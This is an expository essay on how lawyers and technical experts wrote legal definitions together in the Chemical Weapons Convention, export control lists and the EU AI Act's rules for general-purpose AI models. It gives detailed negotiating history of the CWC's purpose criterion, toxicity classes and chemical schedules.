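# How Lawyers and Technical Experts Have Written Legal Definitions of Technology Together: Chemical Weapons, Export Controls and the EU AI Act

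## What a legal definition of a technology must do, and who writes it

A legal definition sets out what a word means in a particular treaty, statute or regulation. Any law that restricts a technology needs one, because its licences, inspections and fines apply only to what the definition covers. Few people have both the technical and the legal knowledge to write one. Chemists know which molecules act like nerve gas and engineers know what makes one chip faster than another, while lawyers know how a judge is likely to interpret a word such as "or". Over the past four decades, lawyers and technical experts have worked together on definitions for chemical weapons, exports of sensitive goods and, most recently, large AI models.

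### What the definition is for

A legal definition determines who has duties. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places some duties on the provider of an AI model and others on the provider of a system built around the model, so a company's duties can depend on where the model ends. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and finds that many of them blur this boundary. It also describes a Chinese criminal case about AlienChat, a chatbot application. The court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material and did not blame the underlying model, because components the developers had put around the model had led it to produce the output.

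A legal definition must also be usable by people who did not write it, such as chemical plant inspectors, customs officers and judges. The *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), a manual for drafters of EU legislation by the legal services of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, connects this with legal certainty, meaning that people can foresee how the law will apply. It notes that civil servants, scientists and judges may all have to carry out the same act. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, treats definitions of AI as legal tools rather than technical descriptions and assumes that no single one is correct. Technical accuracy is of little use if customs officers cannot apply the definition, and a definition that a computer scientist finds crude may still be good if it covers the right companies.

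Courts usually give a word its ordinary meaning if the law doesn't define it. *Technical Meaning and Meanings Fixed by Law*, a chapter on Canadian legislation, sets out this presumption and two exceptions. A definition in the act overrides the ordinary meaning wherever the two conflict, and some words have a technical meaning that the lawmaker intended. Drafting manuals tend to treat definitions as a last resort. In *Minimize definitions*, the US government advises its writers to use definitions "rarely" and never to give a common word an uncommon meaning. Technology law can seldom follow that advice, because terms like "precursor" and "intrusion software" have no settled everyday meaning, and drafters often need to give common words unusual meanings. The export lists, for example, define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

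### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example of the trouble with definitions is an imaginary rule, introduced by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in 1958, that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the rule's core and the doubtful ones its penumbra, as Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) with the example of a working military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet keeping it out seems pointless. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for.

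Schauer replies that the example works only because the word "vehicle" has a meaning apart from the rule's purpose. Nobody would worry that a memorial bed of poppies breaks the rule. That seems right, and the problem for drafters is that the things a word covers may not match the rule's purpose.

Suppose the park's council wants to prevent collisions. Its ban on vehicles is over-inclusive, because it covers things the council doesn't want to exclude, such as the memorial truck. It is also under-inclusive, because it misses things the council does want to exclude, such as a galloping horse. The council might instead ban anything that can go faster than 25 km/h. Speed would then be a proxy for danger, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what the law is meant to control. A park keeper can check speed, but the new rule would admit a heavy, slow lorry and exclude a racing bicycle.

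Real definitions mix these methods. The European Union's guide reproduces one that defines "vehicle" as a motor vehicle intended for use on the road, with at least four wheels and a maximum design speed above 25 km/h, together with its trailers, but excluding rail vehicles, farm and forestry machinery and public-works vehicles. This definition combines an intended use, a number of wheels, a speed and a list of exceptions. It would not suit a ban on vehicles in a park, because it would leave out motorcycles, which have two wheels.

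A translation failure happens when a legal text covers more than its drafters and technical advisers meant, less, or something different, or when experts and enforcers read it differently. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took the vehicle example from the US case *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). Congress had made it a federal crime to move a stolen motor vehicle across state lines, and its definition included any self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails. McBoyle had arranged the flight of a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. An engineer could fairly say that an aeroplane is self-propelled and does not run on rails. But the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, because an ordinary reader of those words would picture something that moves on land, and people deserve fair warning of what the criminal law forbids.

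### What experts want and what lawyers want

The legal writer cares most about fair notice, certainty and stability, because the state may fine or imprison people under the text. The technical writer cares more about accuracy, and about being able to revise the text when the science changes. A chemist who learns of a new nerve agent wants it added to the list of controlled chemicals at once, and an engineer can see that a speed threshold for controlled computers will be out of date in a few years. The two also describe technology differently. Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which AI researchers defined AI by technical function, while policymakers defined it by likeness to human thinking and behaviour.

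*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett 2019) lists six requirements for legal definitions in the EU. A definition must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it must be precise and understandable. It should also be flexible and practicable, meaning that someone can easily tell whether it covers a given case. This use of "must" and "should" ranks precision above flexibility, as a lawyer would, whereas many engineers would rank flexibility higher.

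Drafters cannot fully satisfy all six. The European Union's guide says that simplicity often comes at the expense of precision, and vice versa, and that the right balance depends on who will read the act. Negotiators like vague wording because both sides can sign it, but the guide warns that the EU's Court of Justice may read an unclear provision restrictively, producing the opposite of what the wording was meant to achieve.

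The division between the professions is only rough. A company engineer who has to classify thousands of parts wants certainty as much as any lawyer does, and a government lawyer may well prefer flexible wording that leaves room to act later.

### Three bodies of law

A statute, in the strict sense, is an act that an elected legislature passes, and only one of the three bodies of law comes close to being one.

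The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons and obliges member states to destroy those they have. States began signing it in Paris on 13 January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. A treaty binds states, so each member needs its own laws to bind its companies and citizens. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections. Diplomats drafted the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which had 40 member states and could decide only by consensus (Bernauer, 1990, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*). From 1984 the conference's committee on chemical weapons worked on a "rolling text", an evolving draft with disputed wording in brackets. In 1989 the committee gave legal and political questions to one working group and technical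 issues, including which chemicals the treaty should cover, to another.

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how leave the country. These items are named on a control list, and many are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Much of the content comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has operated since 1996 and agrees its lists by consensus. The Arrangement is not legally binding, so each state puts the lists into its own law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this by regulation, in the Commerce Control List. In the EU, the list is an annex to a regulation on dual-use items. Government officials write the lists at both levels, working with technical staff. The United States also adds items on its own, as it did with advanced AI chips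 in 2022.

The EU AI Act is a regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state, and it is the nearest of the three to a statute. It governs AI in general, but the relevant part here is its rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the Act's term for models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The most capable of them carry extra duties because they pose large-scale risks, which the Act calls "systemic risk". The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 without any rules on GPAI models, and the Council and the Parliament added them during the negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for GPAI models applied from 2 August 2025. The Commission published guidelines on what the terms mean shortly before those duties applied. Cavello and colleagues count the Act's definition among the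 four families from which almost every legal definition of AI derives.

Between them, the drafters of these laws have used eight devices:

- Purpose: under the CWC a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose.
- Graded lists: the CWC's three Schedules sort chemicals by the risk they pose to the treaty, for the sake of declarations and inspections.
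- Families: a single entry describes a molecular structure with variable parts, and so covers many substances at once.
- Design: export law reaches parts and equipment that a maker "specially designed" for a controlled use.
- Performance numbers: the need for a licence depends on whether a computer or chip exceeds a stated speed.
- Technical behaviour: the Wassenaar lists describe "intrusion software" by what the code does on the machine it enters.
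- Generality: the AI Act defines a class of models by the breadth of tasks they can perform.
- Training compute: the AI Act presumes that a model has the high capabilities linked to systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

### A short text above, a long list below

In all three bodies of law, the main text contains a short definition or duty, and the detail is in lower-level provisions, where officials can change it more easily.

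| | Main text | Detail | How the detail changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | Article II defines "chemical weapons" and "toxic chemical" | Annex on Chemicals, with the three Schedules | The Executive Council recommends a change, which stands if no state objects within 90 days |
| Export controls | National law requires a licence for listed items | Control lists, with notes and definitions of terms | Wassenaar states revise their lists, usually every year; governments then amend their own |
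| AI Act | Article 3 defines a GPAI model; Article 51 holds the compute threshold | Annex XIII criteria and Commission guidelines | The Commission can amend the threshold and the annex unless Parliament or Council objects, and it can reissue the guidelines itself |

The two routes differ most in the CWC. Under Article XV of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, an article can be changed only if a majority of all member states votes for the change at a special conference, no state votes against it, and every state that voted for it then ratifies it. Changes to the Annex on Chemicals need no ratification and take effect 180 days after the Director-General gives notice of them. If a state objects, the next regular conference of the members decides. The annex is part of the treaty and as binding as the articles, but it may not replace the treaty's definition, and a note at the head of its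 Schedules states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

EU drafters follow a similar rule. Under the EU's drafting guide, technical material such as lists of products or instructions for customs officers belongs in an annex, which may not create a right or duty that the articles lack. Formally, then, lawmakers make the decisions and experts supply the technical details. In practice, an expert who adds an item to a list gives some company a new duty, often without a vote in any parliament. Most of the joint drafting takes place in these lists.

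How far officials may go in the lower layer depends partly on the courts. Cavello and colleagues point out that US agencies long interpreted and updated the terms of statutes, and that the Supreme Court weakened this practice in 2024, when its *Loper Bright* decision ended the courts' habit of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can still expressly delegate this job to agencies, as it does in the US export control statute, which charges the executive branch with keeping the control list. Cavello and colleagues therefore overstate the ruling's effect when they say that Congress can no longer do so.

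### What the drafters left behind

The CWC has the fullest negotiating record. The committee published its rolling text with every annual report, and delegations registered reservations in footnotes, so a reader can follow a phrase from year to year until the brackets around disputed wording disappear. The United Nations also keeps late versions, including the Conference on Disarmament's 1992 *Draft Convention*. For export controls, the best material is American. The Commerce Department publishes rules with its reasons, often invites comments, and answers them in a later notice. The EU institutions published their separate drafts of the AI Act, and the Commission consulted the public before it wrote the guidelines. Some drafters have also described the process themselves.

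Brackets in a draft text show that somebody objected to a phrase, but seldom show why. Bernauer reports that draft provisions often began as informal papers inside a working group, and that the United States did not publicly explain why it opposed the wider negotiating mandate that most other delegations wanted. Bernauer filled such gaps by talking to delegation members. The Wassenaar states publish their lists but keep their discussions confidential, and negotiators settled the final wording of the AI Act in closed meetings between the three EU institutions. Public comments come mostly from those with the staff to write them, which favours large companies and trade associations. Drafters' recollections are valuable evidence of motives, but the drafters have reputations to protect.

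Copying a definition leaves a different sort of gap, because the reasons for its wording are in someone else's files and may concern a different problem. Cavello and colleagues learned from conversations with legislative staff that drafters often copy whole definitions from earlier laws with little knowledge of the assumptions behind them. Sun and colleagues trace most regulatory and standards definitions of AI models and systems to a few sources, chiefly a textbook by Russell and Norvig and a 2019 paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

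## Defining by purpose: what counts as a chemical weapon

One way to define a chemical weapon is by the projectile that carries it. Delegates to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 did this when they banned projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In April 1915, German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it. Because they fired no projectiles, the attack did not technically breach the ban, as Kenyon (2000) points out in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*.

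The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", however an army delivers them. But it left states free to make and store the gases, and many of the major powers reserved a right to retaliate with them. A ban on possession is harder to write, because it has to work in peacetime, before anyone has been harmed. Chlorine and phosgene were both used as weapons in the First World War, but chlorine also purifies drinking water, and the chemical industry uses phosgene in large quantities. A treaty that banned all poisonous substances would shut down much of that industry.

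The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 offered a solution. It bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful, protective or preventive medical purposes, so the same vial can be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another. That same year, the Soviet Union and its allies adapted this text to propose a treaty on chemical weapons. Under the general purpose criterion, as negotiators called the idea, whether a chemical is a weapon depends on what its holder intends to do with it.

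### The competing criteria

Bernauer describes how delegations in Geneva weighed purpose against several other criteria during the 1970s. Toxicity appealed to many because laboratories could measure it uniformly and because a toxicity limit would also cover substances not yet made. But some very poisonous chemicals are useless as weapons, so West Germany proposed also scoring chemicals on military properties such as shelf life and volatility, and combining the scores into an index.

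Others wanted to define chemical weapons by their effects on the body. Britain suggested "long-term harm" as the dividing line between weapons and the gases police use for riot control, while Sweden complained that words like "lethal" and "harm" themselves needed better definitions.

Defining chemical weapons by purpose covered cases that toxicity alone missed, but intent can't be observed directly. Negotiators therefore used quantity as evidence of intent. A factory that made far more of a poison than civilian customers could need was probably making it for another purpose. By the end of the 1970s, most delegations wanted to define chemical weapons mainly by purpose, with toxicity as a supporting criterion. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union reported that they had agreed on toxicity values for classes of chemicals and would apply the purpose test to each class.

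The 1989 rolling text combined all four criteria. It defined chemical weapons as toxic chemicals, in three classes of toxicity, unless their holder intended them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities were consistent with that purpose. Munitions also counted if they were designed to cause harm through those chemicals' toxic properties, which is a test of both purpose and effect.

### Three classes of poison

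The classes were based on the median lethal dose, the amount of a chemical that kills half of a group of test animals. For injection under the skin, the dose is measured in milligrams of chemical per kilogram of body weight. For inhalation, it is the chemical's concentration in the air multiplied by the minutes of exposure.

| Class | Median lethal dose, injected (mg/kg) | Median lethal dose, inhaled (mg-min/m³) | Status in August 1989 |
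|---|---|---|---|
| Super-toxic lethal | 0.5 or less | 2,000 or less | Agreed |
| Other lethal | Above 0.5, up to 10 | Above 2,000, up to 20,000 | Agreed earlier, then back in brackets |
| Other harmful | Above 10 in one version, no figure in the other | Above 20,000 in one version, no figure in the other | Two rival versions |

Laboratories had used different methods to produce the published toxicity figures, so in 1982 the delegations unanimously adopted standard test procedures. It was harder to set toxicity limits that picked out the right chemicals. According to a footnote to the rolling text, the first limit might have to move slightly so that mustard gas would fall into the top class. The negotiators already knew that mustard gas was a weapon, and they were ready to adjust the limit to fit.

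The bottom class was harder to define. One version included every toxic chemical that the upper two classes left out, with a bracketed phrase about chemicals that normally disable people rather than kill them. The other version used only the median lethal dose, the dose that kills half the test animals. That is not a sensible way to classify a chemical that an army values because it does not kill. Bernauer thought the two versions might be compatible and that the question was how to find a practicable technical definition. Some delegations also wanted a fourth class for "ultra-toxic" chemicals, those with a median lethal dose of 0.1 mg/kg or less.

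Nobody pressed hard for a solution, because the negotiators were also drawing up lists of chemicals for inspection. Once a list named mustard gas, a toxicity figure was not needed to show that the treaty covered it. In June 1992 Adolf von Wagner of Germany, who chaired the committee on chemical weapons, put a complete draft before the Conference on Disarmament. Its definitions had no toxicity classes, and neither did those of the treaty that states signed the following January.

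### Article II, clause by clause

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention begins with a broad definition. It counts "toxic chemicals and their precursors" as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Whether a chemical is a weapon therefore depends on what the holder intends to do with it, and the types and quantities held are a check on the purpose the holder claims.

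A *toxic chemical* is any chemical that can kill people or animals, disable them for a time or injure them permanently through its "chemical action on life processes". The reference to life processes leaves out explosives and napalm, which injure by blast or heat. The definition sets no dose, and almost any chemical is harmful in a large enough amount, so the exception is nearly all that separates weapons from ordinary goods.

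The 1989 text defined a *precursor* as a chemical that takes part in producing a toxic chemical. The final text adds "at any stage" and "by whatever method", so a state cannot argue that an early ingredient, or one used in an unusual process, does not count.

Article II lists four kinds of "purposes not prohibited": peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement. Kenyon explains that the treaty does not just say "peaceful purposes" because it had to allow defensive work such as testing protective equipment. The military clause allows for things like missile fuel, which can be poisonous but is not used for its toxicity.

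Sweden saw a loophole in the protective purposes. Troops who attack with gas need masks too, so an army could prepare for an attack and call it defence. Sweden proposed to permit only protection against "an adversary's use" of chemical weapons. The committee set the proposal aside until it had decided whether to ban preparations for chemical warfare. Article I eventually forbade "any military preparations to use chemical weapons", which is close to wording from another Swedish proposal.

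Without the "types and quantities" clause, a government caught with a thousand tonnes of nerve agent could say that it was testing gas masks. The clause lets an accuser cite the stock itself as evidence. It gives no figures because reasonable amounts differ so much between chemicals. Delegations had failed to agree on any figures in the 1970s.

The definition lists toxic chemicals, munitions and equipment in separate paragraphs and applies to them "together or separately". An empty shell designed to spread nerve agent is therefore a chemical weapon, and so is a drum of the agent without a shell.

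China thought the 1989 wording did not properly reflect the purpose test. It wanted the treaty to use the term "chemical warfare agents" instead, which would also have matched the Geneva Protocol better. No other delegation supported the idea.

### Binary weapons

A binary weapon keeps two chemicals of fairly low toxicity apart until it is on its way to the target, when they mix to form a far more poisonous one. The United States had stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969 and resumed in 1987 with a binary programme. The socialist states demanded that the treaty name these weapons. They proposed adding the term "key component", defined as one that reacts rapidly with the other component, gives a high yield, does much to determine the toxicity of the product, has little or no permitted use and keeps well in storage.

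The United States, with some Western support, answered that the general definition already covered binary weapons. Each of the two components was a precursor, and the draft definition of a toxic chemical applied however and wherever the chemical was produced, including inside a shell in flight.

The Americans had the better legal argument, but there was a real technical worry beneath the dispute. Neither half of a binary weapon has to be very toxic, so a treaty that defined chemical weapons by toxicity could have missed it. Bernauer adds that future components might be harmless substances in wide commercial use, which no treaty could ban outright. The purpose test deals with both problems because it forbids holding even a harmless precursor in order to make a weapon.

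The socialist states nevertheless got the wording they wanted. Under Article II, precursors include "any key component of a binary or multicomponent chemical system", defined by its role in the toxicity of the product and the speed of its reaction. Since any reactant is already a precursor, this wording offers reassurance but has little legal effect. Bernauer had complained in 1989 that political controversy over the American programme was shaping the discussion more than any effort to find a technical solution. The politics then changed. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to end production of chemical weapons, according to a Federation of American Scientists chronology, and the Soviet Union no longer existed by the time of the chairman's draft.

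### Irritants and herbicides

The argument over tear gas and weedkillers began before the negotiations. In 1930 Britain pointed out that the English text of the Geneva Protocol banned poisonous "or other" gases, while the French text banned poisonous gases and "similaires" (similar) ones. Under the French wording, tear gas might be allowed. The dispute became bitter when the United States used both irritants and herbicides on a large scale in Vietnam. In 1969 Sweden sponsored a resolution in the UN General Assembly that defined chemical weapons by their toxic effects on people, animals and plants. It passed, but the United States and two other countries voted against it and many abstained.

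Most states wanted the new treaty to ban the use of both irritants and herbicides in war. They argued that armies used irritants to make other weapons more effective, that such use could escalate to deadlier gases, and that herbicides could do lasting damage to health and the environment. The United States wanted narrow exceptions for using herbicides to clear vegetation around its bases, and for using irritants on rescue missions and against riots in prisoner-of-war camps. It also thought a ban was unrealistic because armies would always have these chemicals available. That argument is weak because it applies equally to chlorine.

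Even delegations that agreed with Sweden had a drafting problem, because farmers spray herbicides and police fire tear gas. The treaty's ban on use was meant to apply in peace as well as war. This mattered especially after Iraq had gassed its own Kurdish citizens and some people had claimed that the Protocol did not apply because it was a rule about war. Classifying tear gas as a chemical weapon would therefore have stopped the police from using it, but banning it only in war would have let a government use on its own people what it could not use on an enemy.

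Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines riot control agents separately, as chemicals on none of the schedules whose irritating or disabling effects "disappear within a short time" after exposure ends. Article I forbids their use "as a method of warfare", and every member must declare which ones it holds. The phrase "method of warfare" came from a sentence that the chairman of talks on herbicides had suggested in 1986. The convention deals with herbicides more briefly. Its preamble recognises that other agreements and international law already prohibit their use in warfare. Article II covers harm to humans or animals but not to plants, so a herbicide would be a chemical weapon if it were sprayed to poison people but not if it were sprayed to strip a forest.

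Kenyon, who ran the commission that prepared for the OPCW, gives two reasons why the United States refused to accept a ban on herbicides. A ban would have helped those who said that the defoliation of Vietnam had broken international law, and the army still wanted clear ground around its defences. The obstacle was political, since chemists could easily tell a herbicide from a nerve agent. The United States also argued that irritants could be more humane than the alternatives, for example when rescuing the crew of a downed aircraft. It has since restated its policy in terms meant to be compatible with the treaty. Article II does not define "method of warfare", and the phrase is loose enough to make that possible.

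### Toxins

Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin from castor beans, but unlike microbes they cannot reproduce. The Biological Weapons Convention had already banned them as weapons, and the socialist states saw no reason to ban them again. Most Western states disagreed, because that treaty has no system of inspections. They also argued that a toxin loaded into a munition is indistinguishable from a chemical weapon, and that many of the agents a future programme might develop would probably be toxins.

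The scientific facts about toxins were hardly in dispute. A toxin is a chemical, and chemists can make some toxins without the organism. The question was political: whether states should have to accept inspections for substances that another treaty covered without inspections. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted mandatory short-notice inspections with no right of refusal, and after that there was less to gain by keeping toxins out of the chemical weapons treaty. In the second half of 1989 the Soviet Union changed its position and agreed that the treaty should cover the most dangerous toxins.

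The final text covers far more than those. Article II applies to toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", so every toxin falls under it. Two of them, ricin and saxitoxin (which algae produce and shellfish can accumulate), also appear on the strictest schedule. A state that makes weapons from toxins now breaks both treaties.

### What counts as law enforcement

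The 1989 text permitted "domestic law enforcement purposes". The chairman's 1992 draft changed this to "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and the treaty kept that wording. "Domestic" now describes only riot control. Read literally, the new phrase allows a state to enforce the law with chemicals outside its own territory. It also treats riot control as one example of law enforcement, so police may perhaps use chemicals that are not riot control agents. Article II defines riot control agents but does not limit the police to them, and it does not define law enforcement.

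A stricter earlier proposal, still in brackets as unagreed text in 1989, would have exempted chemicals for domestic policing only if they fell outside the two lethal toxicity classes and treaty members had approved them. This limit disappeared when the toxicity classes were dropped from the definitions. The remaining requirement, that types and quantities fit the purpose, is a good argument against stocking nerve agent for the police but a poor one against stocking an anaesthetic.

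In September 2002 officials and scientists from 16 countries met in Bratislava to prepare for the treaty's first review. *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference* (Pearson, 2002) reports their concern that work on chemicals for "non-lethal weapons" could seriously erode the treaty. Five weeks later, Chechen militants were holding more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of a drug related to the anaesthetic fentanyl before they stormed the building, and more than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the drug. On a wide reading of the clause, this was law enforcement and the treaty allowed it. On a narrow reading, the treaty prohibited it, because police may use only riot control agents and a drug that makes people unconscious is not one.

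The members took 19 years to decide between the readings, and then only in part. On 1 December 2021 their annual conference voted 85 to 10, with Russia among those against, to adopt an understanding that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The pharmacological case for this is strong. An anaesthetist adjusts the dose to one patient and watches that patient breathe, whereas an aerosol gives everyone in the room a different dose of a drug for which the gap between unconsciousness and death is small.

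A formal amendment of Article II would have failed, because a single vote against can block one. The understanding needed only a two-thirds majority, but it leaves the ambiguous words in place. It does not define law enforcement or cover chemicals that police might deliver in other ways.

### Unknown agents and unseen intentions

The best argument for a purpose test is that it covers substances nobody has thought of yet. Pearson (2006), in *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion*, quotes the OPCW's panel of independent scientists, which concluded in 2003 that without such a broad definition, the treaty would not cover agents "as yet undisclosed or undiscovered". The panel also thought that scientific advances had greatly increased the number of unlisted chemicals that could do serious harm as weapons. The treaty's schedules were never meant to be complete, so the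 Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret, were chemical weapons from the day the treaty took effect if they were held as weapons. Pearson's report from Bratislava rejects the belief, held by some people at the time, that these agents had escaped the treaty because no schedule named them.

The test also covers common industrial chemicals. In 1998 a British, American and Canadian task force named 21 of them as high hazards, including chlorine and ammonia. No government would ban these, and most are on none of the schedules. Under Article II they become weapons when someone intends to poison people with them, whether that is a terrorist group with a lorry-load of chlorine or a state with a stockpile.

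The argument against defining chemical weapons by purpose is that an inspector who opens a drum can identify its contents but not the owner's plans. Criminal courts infer intention from circumstances every day, but usually after the act, whereas arms inspectors are supposed to give warning beforehand. The size of a stock is useful evidence only when it is far too large for its stated use, and a weapons programme can be hidden within normal production of a chemical that has a big civilian market.

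Negotiators answered this objection with the schedules. As Kenyon puts it, the inspectors needed particular chemicals to look for, so the treaty lists the especially dangerous ones and leaves the rest to the general definition. A bracketed sentence in the 1989 text stated that, for the purpose of the Convention, toxic chemicals "are listed in Schedules". A lawyer could have read the list as the definition, which would have excluded unlisted poisons. The final text avoids this reading by referring to toxic chemicals "which have been identified for monitoring", and it does the same for precursors.

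The prohibition covers much more than the OPCW routinely checks. Pearson's 2006 article cites the chemical weapons scholar Julian Perry Robinson, who pointed out that the OPCW's staff look only at the 29 chemicals and 14 families on the schedules. Article VI requires each state to make sure that every other toxic chemical on its territory serves only permitted purposes. The general purpose criterion therefore depends mostly on national offices, and few had done much about it. Pearson was encouraged that Britain's annual report on the treaty for 1999 mentioned the criterion. The report for 2003, six years after the treaty took effect, was the first to give it a whole section.

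## Sorting by risk: how the three schedules of chemicals were made

Under the general purpose criterion, almost any toxic chemical can be a weapon, depending on what its holder intends to do with it. Inspectors cannot visit every plant that handles something toxic, so the negotiators also had to decide which chemicals and plants to watch. Bernauer reports that monitoring could have covered thousands of installations, many of which could quickly switch to making poison gas. Some experts thought the treaty would be harder to verify than any other arms control agreement.

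In the mid-1980s, the socialist states proposed a ban on all commercial production of methylphosphorus compounds, which are starting materials for nerve agents. Western governments replied that this would interfere too much with legitimate industry. The proposal made sense chemically, but it would have treated companies making flame retardants the same as those making sarin.

### Three lists instead of one ban

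Sweden's 1985 paper *A comprehensive approach for elaborating régimes for chemicals* sorted the relevant chemicals into three groups according to the risk they posed to the treaty, meaning the likelihood that somebody would use them for weapons. Each group would have its own rules on reporting, production limits and inspection. Delegations discussed the paper in 1986 and wrote its basic approach into their committee's report. They still disagreed about whether to select chemicals by toxicity, purpose or risk, but Sweden's scheme could accommodate all three views because toxicity and likely purpose both affect the risk.

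For some years negotiators then kept adding to the lists, which belonged to the article on permitted activities, while the definitions in Article II hardly changed. In September 1988 Sweden proposed considering the two articles together. During the 1989 session the delegations moved the lists, the guidelines for adding chemicals to them, the toxicity figures and the testing procedures into a new Annex on Chemicals. This made the main text shorter and easier to read and gave the technical experts one document to work on.

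### Danger and civilian use

Bernauer explains that "risk" combined the hazard of a chemical with what somebody could use it for. The negotiators also considered how far a listing would disturb peaceful industry, and the treaty's guidelines show how much this mattered. According to ISP's *Bilaga om kemikalier, lista 1-3*, the Swedish text of the annex, a chemical is a candidate for Schedule 1 if a state has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. The guidelines for Schedule 3, which NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* reproduces for Indian companies, also count past production, stockpiling or use as a weapon, so this history cannot determine whether a chemical belongs on the strictest list or the mildest.

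A chemical's schedule depends on how much civilian use it has. A Schedule 1 chemical has little or no peaceful use, while industry may make a Schedule 3 chemical in large commercial quantities. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because plastics manufacturers need it in bulk. The schedules therefore rank chemicals by how suspicious it is to have them, which is more useful to an inspector than a ranking by toxicity.

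Robert Mathews, an Australian defence chemist who helped to draft the treaty, gives the official labels for the three levels. They are "a high risk", "a significant risk" and "a risk", according to Mathews (2008), in *Other Chemical Production Facilities Inspections*, a talk to the treaty's member states. The treaty attaches different duties to each level:

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
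|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | Little or none | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Often very large |
| Examples | Sarin, mustard gas | Thiodiglycol, amiton | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |
| Production limit | One tonne per state | None | None |
| A plant must report above | 100 g a year, for medicine and research | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes a year |
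| Routine inspections above | The same 100 g | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

Thiodiglycol shows why Schedule 2 exists. It can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction step, but industry also makes it in considerable quantities for inks, dyes and other products. A production limit would have hurt those manufacturers, so the treaty instead requires them to report their production and admit inspectors.

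### Where to set the numbers

Negotiators disagreed over the reporting and inspection thresholds for Schedule 2. The United States wanted to base them on "militarily significant quantities", because a few grams in a laboratory do not threaten any state's security. It proposed that plants making up to one tonne a year should report nothing, plants making one to ten tonnes should report annually, and inspections should start above ten tonnes.

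East Germany objected that nobody could define a militarily significant quantity, since it depends on an operation's aim and location. France had assumed, for a proposal of its own, that three days of chemical retaliation would take about 4,000 tonnes for a superpower and 1,000 for any other country. Several small plants could also each stay under the limit and together make enough for a war. The East German method started from one tonne of the most effective agent in Schedule 1 and compared other chemicals with it.

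The treaty appears to have borrowed from both. The thresholds for Schedule 2 precursors are the American ones, one tonne for reporting and ten for inspections. The thresholds for the toxic chemicals on the same schedule are lower and vary by chemical, down to one kilogram for BZ, a mentally disabling drug that the United States once stockpiled as a weapon.

Negotiators disagreed over who could make Schedule 1 chemicals. The draft confined nearly all production to a single small facility in each country. American negotiators thought this unrealistic because companies and universities also make tiny amounts for research. The socialist states resisted exceptions until the discussion was changed by the case of nitrogen mustard, a blister agent that doctors also use to treat cancer. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Eighty-First Plenary Meeting* (1988), East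 Germany's ambassador accepts an exception for this one drug and another for laboratories making no more than 10 or 100 grams a year. Negotiators later generalised the exceptions, so nitrogen mustard could stay on the strictest list without depriving patients of it.

The single facility also had to be small, so the experts had to define "small". For several years they tried to define "production capacity" with a sentence and a mathematical formula, but no formula suited every part of the treaty. For the small facility they described the equipment instead. Its reaction vessels must not be set up for continuous operation, and none may hold more than 100 litres. An inspector can check both by looking. Elsewhere the treaty keeps the experts' sentence but replaces the formula with "nameplate capacity", the output a plant has shown in a test run, which engineers already knew how to state.

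### The list that failed

A fourth list, proposed in 1985, was to cover very poisonous chemicals that no army had yet turned into weapons. Its supporters also wanted it to identify factories that could switch quickly to making nerve agents, since plants that handle such chemicals have the safety equipment that nerve agent production requires.

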